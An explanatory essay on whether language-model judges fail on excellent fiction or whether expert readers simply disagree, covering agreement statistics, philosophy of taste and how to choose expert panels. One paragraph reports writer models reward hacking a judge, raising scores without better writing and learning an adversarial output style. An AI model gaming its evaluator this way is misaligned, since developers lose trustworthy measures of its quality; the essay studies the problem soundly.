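# Judge Failure or Expert Disagreement? Finding Out Why Language-Model Judges Stall on Excellent Writing

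## Two explanations for a judge that cannot rank excellent writing

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores texts or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to measure how well other models perform, to provide the signal that trains those models, and to label data. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines all three uses. Researchers usually test a judge by collecting human ratings of the same texts and counting how often the judge agrees with them. On stories, poems and essays, agreement with professional writers and editors tends to rise as judges improve and then stall. The level at which it stalls is the observed ceiling. The problem is worst in the top range, where every text is at least competent and differences in quality are small.

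One experiment shows how hard a judge's poor score is to interpret. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model writes a worse story when its user reveals the requirements over five to nine turns instead of all at once. The 160 tasks set requirements such as second-person narration, an exact phrase or a particular ending. Six open-weight models wrote a story for each task both ways, which gave 960 matched pairs. To check an automated judge against people, the researchers drew 30 pairs, hid which story came from which condition, and gave each pair to one reviewer. The reviewer chose among five answers, from "A clearly better" through a tie to "B clearly better", once for constraint following and once for overall creative quality. The judge's answer leaned the same way as the reviewer's in 63.3%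 of pairs on constraint following and 40.0% on creative quality. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where zero means no better than chance, was 0.544 for constraint following and 0.078 for creative quality.

The data don't show whether the judge can tell a good story from a dull one or can only tick off a checklist, because each pair had one reviewer and nobody knows how often a second would have agreed with the first. At 40% agreement, the judge performed poorly if two reviewers would have matched on 90% of the pairs, but about as well as a person if they would have matched on 42%.

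Because ties were allowed, two people picking at random among the three possible verdicts would agree a third of the time, so 40% agreement does not mean that the judge did worse than chance. The exact chance level depends on how often each side calls a tie. The sample is also small, with agreement on 12 of 30 pairs, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 25% to 58%.

When the researchers swapped the order of the two stories, the judge still preferred the same story in 83.3% of pairs on creative quality, compared with 76.7% on constraint following. So the judge probably had a fairly steady preference about quality that the reviewers did not share, rather than guessing. It remains unclear whether the reviewers should have shared it. The stories came from models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, far from the best writers of 2026, so the experiment illustrates the problem of judging excellent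 writing but does not measure it.

### The competing explanations

The judge may have discernment failure, meaning that it cannot detect differences in quality that competent readers agree on. Or the experts themselves may be divided, so that there is no agreed answer to detect and any verdict will contradict many of them.

Researchers usually reduce several human ratings to one "gold label" per item and score the judge against it. This hides which of the two explanations is correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that the method works when each item has a single correct rating but fails when the criteria are ambiguous or the raters disagree for principled reasons. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they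 selected by allowing for more than one reasonable rating. Judging toxicity is very different from judging literary merit, but the assumption of a single correct rating probably fits fiction no better.

Both explanations have some evidence behind them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) supports discernment failure. It studied about 1,200 concepts, such as "comic voice" or the coherence of a story's invented world. One model labelled texts according to a concept, and a second model saw only the labelled texts and tried to reconstruct the instruction. The researchers estimated that even larger models would not eventually succeed on some concepts. Yet people agreed moderately or highly on 76% of the concepts on which the models struggled. That is a gap between readers and models, though agreeing that a text has a comic voice is easier than agreeing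 which of two fine comic stories is better.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 317 million recorded judgments on 2.8 million texts, including reader votes, book deals and magazine picks. Models trained on those choices predicted them better than models restricted to written criteria and simple programs. In humour, creative writing and peer review, written criteria captured only 61–85% of the preference, compared with 85% or more in fields such as code and journalism. A judge working from a rubric may therefore miss something that readers share. But the analysis does not measure how much noise and personal preference contribute to the choices, which one needs to know before blaming the judge.

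A third possibility is that the raters were unsuitable or worked under bad conditions. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) notes that variation in human ratings can be either meaningful signal or error. Chehbouni and colleagues collect evidence that error is common. A review of twenty years of human evaluation found criteria without definitions and instructions without examples, and interviews with practitioners revealed confusion about what expertise annotators need. Even a good rater can add spurious disagreement if the form forces a choice between two answers that both seem reasonable. Singh and colleagues allowed ties, but they do not report their pairwise reviewers' literary expertise.

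Which explanation is correct matters in practice when the judge is weaker than the writer it supervises, because a writer in training learns whatever raises its score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking in writers trained against a judge that answered without reasoning. Their scores rose without their writing improving. A reasoning judge gave better results but could still be exploited. Writers trained against it did well under the study's gold-standard judge, but their success on one public benchmark came from learning an effective adversarial style of output.

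A better judge can fix a failure of discernment, because there is an agreed answer for it to find. Where experts divide evenly, a stronger model can learn to predict one camp, or the average of the camps, but it cannot become more correct. If a developer mistakes a blind spot in the judge for a matter of taste, the writer remains free to exploit it. A developer who makes the opposite mistake will train the judge on arbitrary labels and then penalize the writer for half of its good stories.

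### How a judge gives its verdict

One of the two kinds of judge in this literature is the prompted judge, a general-purpose model given written instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes typical prompts, which tell the model to act as an expert evaluator, supply the question and the response, and ask for reasoning followed by a scalar rating, a whole number from 1 to 10. In a pairwise choice, the model sees two responses and selects the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls these methods direct assessment and pairwise comparison, and notes that a rubric listing the criteria can reduce bias and make decisions more consistent.

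A reward model is a judge that developers train on human choices. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces a single number *r* for each text, and adjust the whole until the text that people chose scores above the text they rejected. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

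P(text 1 preferred to text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The chance that one text is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, a lead of 0.1 gives it about 52%, and equal scores give each text 50%.

Under this formula, if annotators split evenly over two stories, the training objective is at its best when the reward model gives both the same score. A reward model that cannot detect any difference between the stories will also score them equally, even if every editor prefers the same one. Only the human ratings distinguish these cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth as answers to mathematical problems are, since two reasonable annotators may disagree and a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

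### Putting a number on agreement

Studies of judges repeatedly use four measures of agreement. All four can be calculated by hand for a small invented example in which two editors rate six stories from 1 (weak) to 3 (excellent).

| Story | Editor A | Editor B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

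Percentage agreement is the share of identical ratings, here four of six, or 67%. It makes no allowance for luck.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Editor A gave each rating twice; editor B gave one 1, two 2s and three 3s. If both had assigned those same ratings at random, they would have matched on a third of the stories on average. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.67 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.50. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weighted version, which Singh and colleagues report, also accounts for how far apart two ratings are. With quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. The average squared difference in the table is 0.33, compared with 1.33 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.33/1.33 = 0.75. It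 is higher than plain kappa because the editors never differ by more than a point.

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same plan, with the formula 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). The expected disagreement is the average squared difference over every possible pair of the twelve pooled ratings, which is 1.39. Alpha is then 1 − 0.33/1.39 = 0.76. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and, as *K-Alpha Calculator* describes, with a definition of distance that suits the scale, whether unordered categories, ranks or quantities. For unordered categories, *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* found very similar values for alpha and Fleiss' kappa, a statistic related to Cohen's kappa that handles more than two raters, so the choice between them hardly matters there.

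The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the spread in ratings that comes from the texts. Analysis of variance divides the spread in the table into 0.600 from differences between stories, 0.033 from editor B's greater leniency, and 0.133 left over. The ICC is 0.600/0.766, or 0.78. If only the ranking matters, B's leniency is excluded and the ICC rises to 0.82. Using the average of both editors' ratings instead of one editor's raises it further, to 0.90. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) insist in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that researchers state which version they used, because an ICC is impossible to interpret without that information.

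If we keep only stories 4, 5 and 6, the best of the set, the editors still agree on two stories of three, the same 67%. But B gave only 3s, so chance alone would produce that much agreement, and kappa falls from 0.50 to zero. Weighted kappa, alpha and the ICC also fall to zero, although neither editor has changed a rating. Geijer and colleagues describe a similar effect, the "kappa paradox", in which raters agree on most cases but kappa is low because one category dominates. A low coefficient among excellent texts may therefore come from the narrow selection of texts rather than from disagreement between the experts.

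### What human agreement does to the reading

The same kind of judge failure can be interpreted once we know how closely human annotators agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. When a judge departs from ratings this uniform, disagreement among the annotators is unlikely to explain it, and the judge is the more likely cause.

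*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot in astronomy, points instead to disagreement among the human raters. They agreed with one another on 41–44% of labels, a kappa of 0.17. The judge agreed with the expert slightly better than another human did. These figures don't show that the judge is at fault, and the paper proposes redesigning the labels. Two frontier models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, so validating one model against the other would have given a reliability more than three times that of the human raters.

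Agreement between models can also reveal a fault they share. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares machine-written literature reviews, pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time on overall usefulness. Two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every dimension, even where they matched the experts poorly. The paper attributes this to a shared preference for surface polish. Because the experts agreed so often, subjectivity is a weak explanation for the judges' failure to match them.

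Singh and colleagues measured agreement between readers in another part of their study. Three unpaid volunteers rated the stories in 50 other pairs from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.036 for originality to 0.232 for craft. Such low agreement supports the explanation that there is no agreed answer. But automated scores correlated with the volunteers' average at between 0.44 and 0.63, which would not happen if the judge could not discern quality at all. The scale, the pairs and the scoring procedure all differed from those of the 30-pair test, so these figures cannot replace a second reviewer in that test.

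Very low human agreement also makes the test of a judge unreliable. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a procedure for deciding whether a judge can replace a human annotator, allows the judge a wider margin when the humans disagree more. In its simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and the paper advises against using the procedure below 0.2. The volunteers' agreement on originality and characterization is below 0.2, if the coefficients are roughly comparable.

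A diagnosis therefore has to begin with the experts and test the judge afterwards. Researchers first decide what would count as a correct verdict on two good texts. They then choose the experts, have several of them rate the same texts, and measure how far they agree. They also check whether the experts agree more readily on flaws than on excellence, and separate lasting differences of taste from noise. These results determine the attainable maximum, the highest agreement with experts that any judge could reach. Next, researchers test the judge on agreed pairs, where nearly all the experts prefer the same text, and on split pairs, where the experts divide. They also try a better judge to see whether the gap closes. They should settle on a cause and choose how to supervise the writer only after these results are in.

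## Deciding what a correct verdict would be

In an invented case, twenty-four fiction editors read two short stories about a widow clearing out her husband's workshop. One is spare, with nine hundred words, short sentences and no mention of grief. The other is ornate, with long sentences, a digressive narrator and a metaphor for nearly every tool on the bench. All the editors would publish either story, but when they have to say which is better, twelve choose each. A language-model judge then picks the ornate one.

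The editors' vote doesn't settle whether the judge is wrong, because that depends on what would make either answer right. Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century. Their accounts lead to different ways of scoring the judge and different predictions about how the editors will vote again after rereading and discussing the stories.

### The joint verdict of good critics

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), accepts that beauty is a feeling in the reader and not a quality of the text. But he argues that nobody considers all readers' responses equally good when the works differ greatly in quality. Everyone would find it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, as Milton's equal. We treat tastes as equal only when the works seem nearly equal. Works in the top range are nearly equal, so Hume's argument is weakest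 where language-model judges stall.

Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what separates good critics from bad ones. Two men taste a cask of wine that is expected to be excellent. Both call it good, but one notices a faint taste of leather and the other a faint taste of iron. The company laughs at them both until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Each man had detected something real that the company had missed. Hume calls this ability delicacy, and he thinks that small qualities in a mixture test it better than strong flavours do. A judge with discernment failure, like the people who laughed, misses qualities that are really there.

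Delicacy is one of Hume's five marks of a good critic. The others are practice in the art, wide comparison between works, freedom from prejudice, and the good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. The "joint verdict" of people who have all five is his true standard of taste. On this account, which story is better is a fact about how qualified readers respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* stresses that Hume did not think verdicts of taste could be true or false in themselves, so a bad critic's response is worse but not false.

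The five marks let a researcher identify good critics without looking at their verdicts. This answers the standard objection that the definition is circular, with the best stories being those that good critics admire and good critics being the people who admire the best stories. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, many recent commentators find a regress instead, because someone must now decide whether a critic is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons, and those are evaluative questions too. Hume treats these as "questions of fact, not of sentiment", which people can argue about as they argue about other disputed facts.

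That answer partly solves the problem. A researcher can check how long an editor has worked with short fiction, hide the authors' names to limit prejudice, and plant a small flaw to see who notices it. Good sense is harder to check. Even an editor who notices every flaw may have no special authority to rank spare writing above ornate writing.

Hume makes an exception for this kind of case. He considers differences in taste blameless when they come from temperament, age or the customs of a country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He also concludes that no standard can decide between simplicity and ornament, but adds that a critic who approves of one style and condemns all the rest is plainly wrong. So an editor can prefer the spare story without blame, but would be wrong to call the other story bad because it is ornate.

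Scholars disagree about how much this exception concedes. Some take Hume's critics to be ideal figures who never disagree, while others take them to be real people with unavoidable leanings. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) offers a reading in which the critics' joint verdict sets the standard because it includes their blameless differences, not because they converge. The correct verdict on the two stories might then be that both are excellent and that good critics differ over which they prefer, in which case a judge that named a single winner would leave out part of the verdict.

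### A claim on everyone that nobody can prove

Editors usually say that the ornate story is better, not that they lean towards it, and they expect colleagues to agree eventually. Immanuel Kant builds his account on this habit in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). He starts from two sayings, that everyone has his own taste and that there is no disputing about taste, and points out that people still quarrel about it. By a dispute he means an argument that proofs could settle. A quarrel requires only the hope of agreement, but that hope would make no sense if each verdict held for one person alone.

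The result is what Kant calls an antinomy, a pair of claims that both seem right and seem to contradict each other:

- Judgments of taste do not rest on concepts, because if they did we could prove them.
- Judgments of taste do rest on concepts, because if they did not we could not even quarrel about them, or claim that others ought to agree.

Kant's solution is that "concept" means different things in the two claims. A verdict of taste rests on an indefinite concept rather than a definite one. This concept is the idea of something beyond possible experience that underlies both the object and the people who judge it. Nobody can know anything through such an idea, so it can't be used to prove a verdict, but he thinks it is enough to support the claim to everyone's agreement.

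In the example, a definite concept would be a rule such as "the better story has fewer unnecessary words". With such a rule, an editor could prove that the spare story is better without having enjoyed either. Kant holds that no such rule is possible, since a verdict that followed from one would no longer be a verdict of taste. He also denies that a verdict is correct merely because many people share it. Someone who gives a verdict of taste claims that others *ought* to agree, but does not predict that they will. A vote of twelve to twelve therefore refutes neither side, and a vote of twenty-four to none would not prove the verdict correct, which is a problem for anyone who scores judges against a panel.

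Kant still has to show that anyone is entitled to demand agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* sets out his argument. When we recognize something as green or square, imagination and understanding cooperate to bring it under a concept. When we find something beautiful, they cooperate freely, without applying any particular concept, and we feel this as pleasure. We may demand that others agree that a thing is green. Kant reasons that we may therefore also demand agreement about the free cooperation, because it shows the mental condition on which all such knowledge depends.

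The most serious objection is a dilemma. If this free cooperation occurs whenever we perceive anything, everything should strike us as beautiful. If it occurs only sometimes, it requires something more than ordinary knowledge does, so the right to demand agreement that something is green does not extend to beauty. Most defenders choose the second option and try to repair the argument. One of them, Henry Allison, reads Kant as showing only that demands for agreement can be legitimate in general. That may save Kant's argument, but it does little to settle whether a particular demand is justified in the case of the two stories. Kant's central case is also a person calling a single object beautiful, and ranking two accomplished works is a further step.

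### True by one standard and false by another

Perhaps neither group of editors has made a mistake. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2003) defines such a case as one where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, Felicity thinks the opposite, and both have looked at plenty of work by each painter.

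He then gives a short proof that this is impossible. Applied to the stories, the proof starts with one editor who believes that the spare story is better and another who believes that it is not. The story either is better or is not, so one of them believes something untrue. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody can find out which.

One could escape the proof by treating each verdict as a report of the editor's own preference. "I prefer the spare story" and "I prefer the ornate story" can both be true, but then the editors are not disagreeing. Kölbel adds that people can distinguish the two kinds of claim in hindsight. After a day with the paintings, someone may conclude that her earlier belief that Matisse was better was false, even though she did prefer him at the time. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) says that he called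 fish sticks delicious at ten, now says they are not, and takes himself to disagree with his younger self.

Kölbel keeps the disagreement and changes the premise about mistakes. He proposes that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from *one's own* perspective, where a perspective is a function that assigns truth or falsity to each proposition. "The spare story is better" can then be true from one editor's perspective and false from another's. An editor who has forgotten how the ornate story ends may still be mistaken about it by this standard, and a second look or a talk with a colleague could expose the mistake.

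The main objection is that the disagreement disappears again, because if each editor is right from her own perspective, they may be talking past each other. MacFarlane shows that two people do not necessarily disagree when one accepts exactly what the other rejects. If one person says at two o'clock that Joe is sitting, and another denies at three o'clock that Joe is sitting, they have not disagreed, because Joe may have stood up in between. He answers the objection in the commentary *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism* by arguing that both parties can accept that if one of them is accurate the other is not, even though they differ over which one is accurate. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, argues that relativists do not solve the problem as they promised to.

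Carter's *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* raises a more practical complaint, that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to revise its belief. Yet editors do change their minds when a colleague disagrees. A relativist can reply that the colleague has usually pointed out something the editor overlooked, so the disagreement came from an ordinary error and wasn't faultless. If so, relativism explains only the disagreement that remains when nobody has overlooked anything.

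Under relativism, "Which story is better?" has no complete answer until someone names a standard. If a judge is asked which story is better by the standards of a particular magazine's editors, there may well be a correct answer, and the judge can get it wrong.

### Comparable, but neither better nor equal

The ballot in the example assumed that one story must be better. Even a ballot that allows ties assumes that two comparable stories are either unequal or exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being on a par. Her case begins with the small-improvement argument, which here concerns a single editor who knows both stories well:

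1. The editor judges that neither story is better than the other.
2. The writer of the spare story replaces a flat closing sentence, which makes that story slightly better than it was.
3. The editor still does not judge the revised spare story better than the ornate one.
4. If the original stories had been exactly equal, anything better than the one would also have been better than the other.
5. So the original stories were not equal.

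If two bags balance on a pair of scales, adding a coin to either bag tips the scales. But a small improvement to either story does not make the editor prefer it. So if her judgments are correct, neither story was better and they were not equally good.

This leaves open the possibility that the stories are incomparable, like a sonnet and a bridge. Chang uses a second argument to rule that out. It starts with a clumsy ornate story, so poor that the spare one is plainly better, which means the two are comparable. If we improve the clumsy story in tiny steps, each in a single respect, it eventually becomes the accomplished ornate one. It is hard to believe that any one step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so the accomplished stories must also be comparable, and therefore on a par. The argument's weak point is that it resembles the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain seems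 to turn a few grains into a heap, although enough of them clearly do.

The strongest objection to the small-improvement argument is that the editor may just be unsure. Someone comparing two crowds of about a thousand people may be unable to tell which is larger, even after one more person joins the first crowd. Yet either one crowd is larger or they are the same size. John Broome has defended a related explanation, that "better than" is vague, so there is no definite answer about which story is better and no need for a fourth relation. Chang replies that we sometimes know the relevant facts, as when we compare the taste of a cup of coffee with that of a cup of tea. She also argues that we can settle a vague case, such as whether to call a thinning man bald, by arbitrary decision, whereas a hard comparison still seems to leave a real question after a coin flip.

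If the two stories are on a par, it is wrong to answer either that the ornate story is better or that they are equal. Singh and colleagues let their reviewers choose a tie, but that choice does not show whether a reviewer found the stories equal, found them on a par, or could not tell.

### What the editors would do next

The twelve-to-twelve vote fits all of these accounts. A follower of Hume can say that some of the editors lack practice, or that their differences are blameless. A Kantian never expected actual agreement. A relativist can say that the editors apply two different standards, and someone who believes in parity can say that the ballot forced them to choose without sufficient reason. Low agreement alone therefore can't establish any of these positions, however many editors vote. Researchers learn more by changing something and seeing whether the votes change.

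If there is a fact that good critics converge on, discussion and training should raise agreement. Hume describes two ways this could happen. He warns that florid beauty can please at first and grow tiresome later, so a second reading might move votes away from the ornate story if its brilliance is superficial. He also observes that many people with a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. An editor might show her colleagues that the widow's silence about one particular tool sets up the last line of the spare story, which could give those who had missed it a good reason to change their votes.

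But people also come to agree because one of them is senior or persuasive. MacFarlane notes that speakers who have no shared standard of taste may keep making their claims to establish one. Researchers can partly control for this by splitting the editors into eight groups of three that never meet, and taking a private vote after each discussion. If each group followed its most forceful member, and those members were equally likely to favour either story, the chance of all eight groups choosing the same story would be 1 in 128. If the groups agree internally but half choose each story, discussion has produced conformity rather than convergence on a fact. Unanimity across groups would be better evidence, though it could still come from a shared education, such as training in workshops that prize economy and so favour the spare story. Hume's remedy was to look for admiration that lasts across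 generations and countries.

A relativist expects a stable, reasoned division instead. After rereading and discussion, each editor keeps her preference, gives reasons for it, describes the other story's merits fairly, and chooses the same way between another spare story and another ornate one. But Hume's exception for blameless differences leads to the same prediction, and he explicitly applies it to simplicity and ornament, so no vote on these two stories could distinguish between the two accounts. This hardly matters for scoring the judge, since preferring the ornate story is not an error on either account.

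Researchers need to distinguish expert disagreement from prejudice. Two schools of editors can give fluent reasons for their preferences for decades without either reading the other's favourites properly. One check is to ask editors who prefer spare writing to choose between two versions of an ornate story, one of which has a small defect. If they cannot see the difference, their low opinion of the story deserves less weight. Editors who prefer ornate writing can be tested the same way with a spare story.

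Kant's account gives researchers the least to observe. If it is right, we should expect editors to keep arguing as if agreement mattered, and no written rubric to settle the ranking. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria captured only part of people's preferences in creative writing. That finding is consistent with Kant's account, but also with Hume's view that the rules of art are generalizations from experience, and with the simpler possibility that someone could write a better rubric.

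Parity leads to the most specific prediction, which is that slightly improving one story will not settle the choice. Suppose that 21 of the 24 editors prefer the revised spare story to the original. The original and the ornate story split the vote evenly, so they have equal scores under the Bradley–Terry model, and the revised story should also beat the ornate one 21 to 3. If the result is 13 to 11, one score per story cannot account for all three votes.

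That result would still not establish parity, because twelve editors who firmly prefer spare prose and twelve who firmly prefer ornate prose would produce it too. All of them would see that the new ending is better, but it would change the choice of only the one editor who was nearly undecided. Researchers therefore have to follow individual editors and let them decline to choose. A relativist expects each editor to have had a definite preference from the start. If the stories are on a par, many editors should decline to rank them, prefer the revised ending to the old one, and then decline again when they compare the revised story with the ornate one. Editors who had judged the stories exactly equal should now choose the revised one.

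Editors who are unsure which story is better will behave much like editors who find the stories on a par. More time and discussion should help unsure editors decide, but should not settle a real case of parity. If editors remain undecided, the cause could still be vagueness, as Broome argues, rather than parity. Forcing a choice removes most of this information, although editors without a settled preference will often choose differently when they rate the same stories again. Repeat ratings may still miss parity if, as Chang argues in later work, people can resolve a choice between options on a par by committing to one. An editor who has committed to spare fiction in this way will vote for it every time, just as an editor who has always thought it better would.

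## Choosing the experts and measuring how far they agree

However researchers define a correct verdict, they need readers whose opinions on good writing deserve weight, and they need to know how far those readers agree. Some published studies report that experts agree closely about creative writing and others that they barely agree at all, but most of this apparent conflict disappears when the figures are put on the same scale.

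### One result that looks like two

A well-known low figure for agreement between readers comes from the Educational Testing Service. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 distinguished readers to grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to see how the readers' opinions differed.

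The 53 readers disagreed a lot. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because a few unusual readers among 53 can fill most of a nine-point scale. The median correlation between readers, 0.31, is more informative. More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader. The rest included substantial agreement on merit, as well as differences between five "schools of thought" that graded by different standards.

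Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, recounts that writing scholars, himself included, criticized the study for reducing readers' responses to five factors (ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor) and for inspiring a long line of rubrics. He now argues that Diederich wanted to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences, not a formula for a single score. This dispute is about how people used the factors and does not affect the 0.31 figure.

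The high figures mostly come from psychologists who use the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts independently rate creative work by their own sense of what is creative, without a rubric or any requirement to explain their ratings. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) gave 205 college students about ten minutes each to write a science-fiction haiku. Ten published poets then rated every poem from 1 to 6. The researchers report an alpha of 0.83, which they consider good.

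This alpha is Cronbach's, a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. It estimates panel reliability, the expected correlation between the average ratings of two panels of the same size. Diederich's 0.31 is single-rater reliability, the expected correlation between two individuals' ratings. An average of ten ratings is much steadier than one, so the two numbers can't be compared until one is converted.

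The conversion rests on a simple idea. Suppose that the spread in one poet's ratings consists of 33 parts that all the poets share and 67 parts that they don't. When researchers average ten poets, the shared part stays at 33, while the rest largely cancels out and shrinks to a tenth of its size, 6.7. The shared part is now 33 out of 39.7, or 83%. The Spearman–Brown formula expresses this for any number of raters *k*, where *r* is single-rater reliability and *R* is panel reliability:

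R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving for *r* gives the formula that works backwards from a panel to one of its members:

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

For the ten poets, the single-rater reliability is 0.83 / (10 − 9 × 0.83) = 0.83 / 2.53 = 0.328, or about 0.33. Kaufman and colleagues also report an adjusted alpha of 0.804, which would lower the single-rater figure to 0.29. Using 0.328 in the first formula gives the expected reliability of other panels of similar poets. For three poets, it is 0.984 / 1.656, or 0.59. The table gives the corresponding results for Diederich's readers and for 106 students who rated the same poems as the poets.

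| Panel size | Poets | Diederich's readers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

So the two studies found nearly the same agreement, though the first alarmed its authors and the second reassured them. The match is this close partly by luck, since freshman essays are very different from tiny poems. But anyone who cites the first study to show that literary experts disagree, or the second to show that they agree, is mistaking an effect of panel size for a difference in how far experts agree.

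A single-rater reliability of 0.33 is low. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, two poets will put a random pair of poems in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Two panels of ten poets would agree about 81% of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha is closer to a single-rater figure than to a panel's, so the alphas for the volunteers who rated stories for Singh and colleagues understate how reliable their averaged ratings would be. Their alpha for craft was 0.232, compared with the poets' 0.83, but a panel of ten such volunteers would have a reliability of roughly 0.75. For originality, where their alpha was 0.036, ten would reach only about 0.27, because averaging does little when raters barely agree to begin with. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean essays, found the same pattern. For organization, reliability was 0.621 for one reader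 and 0.831 for the mean of three, as the formula predicts. For creativity and natural phrasing, it stayed low even after averaging.

The formula assumes that the new panel members resemble the old ones and that the texts are just as varied. If Diederich's readers had graded only the best thirty papers, the 0.31 and every other figure in their column would probably have been lower.

### Who should sit on the panel

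Amateurs are cheaper than poets, but the students in Kaufman's study looked like better raters because there were more than a hundred of them. The full panel's alpha was 0.935, and for ten students it falls to 0.575. The students also rated more generously, with a mean of 4.47 compared with the poets' 3.09.

A difference in generosity alone would not matter, but the two groups also ranked the poems differently, and their average ratings correlated at only 0.216. Neither group's average was noisy enough to explain such a low correlation. The students shared a standard, but it was mostly not the one the poets shared. Kaufman and colleagues warn that a high alpha proves only that raters share some standard, which may be the wrong one.

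Expert and lay readers can have opposite preferences when comparing model-written stories with human ones. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas collected stories of about five sentences from 60 people and 60 models. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The raters did not know who had written each story. On a five-point creativity scale, experts scored the human stories 1.25 points higher than the models' stories, while lay readers scored the models' stories 1.19 points higher. Three language-model judges favored the models' stories by more than the lay readers did, scoring them 1.85 points higher.

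The researchers then looked for features that predicted the ratings. Experts gave higher scores to stories that differed from the other stories on the same three words. Lay readers and judges gave those stories lower scores, and gave higher scores to stories with more distinct words. The researchers suggest that untrained readers can mistake complexity for creativity. If so, validating a judge against lay readers would have hidden its weakness, because the lay readers shared it.

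This result calls for caution because the "experts" were two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience, not professional writers, and because they read all 431 stories, while the lay readers averaged about 14 each. The models used the phrase "in the heart of the" 33 times, which will irritate someone who reads hundreds of their stories, but someone who reads only a few won't notice. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from how many stories they read rather than from expertise. A better design would give lay readers and experts the same number of stories.

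Trained readers also agree with each other more than untrained readers do when choosing the better excerpt. Spangher and colleagues, in their work on articulation, list a kappa of about 0.42 for readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree and 0.08 for lay readers.

Lay readers' judgments are still valid. Kaufman and colleagues compare them to those of the voters in the People's Choice Awards, whose favourites often differ from the Academy's. Lay readers are the right people to ask about what will sell, but testing whether a judge can rank excellent literary fiction requires people who regularly choose among accomplished manuscripts, which means working writers and editors.

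Teachers are the natural choice for judging student work. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that creative-writing teachers might judge beginners' poems better than prize-winning poets do, because they know what beginners can do. The same reasoning is a reason not to rely on teachers alone for the best writing, unless they also read or edit published work. A reader's profession is only a rough guide to their judgments. In Diederich's study, the readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so a panel of writers and editors will not necessarily agree.

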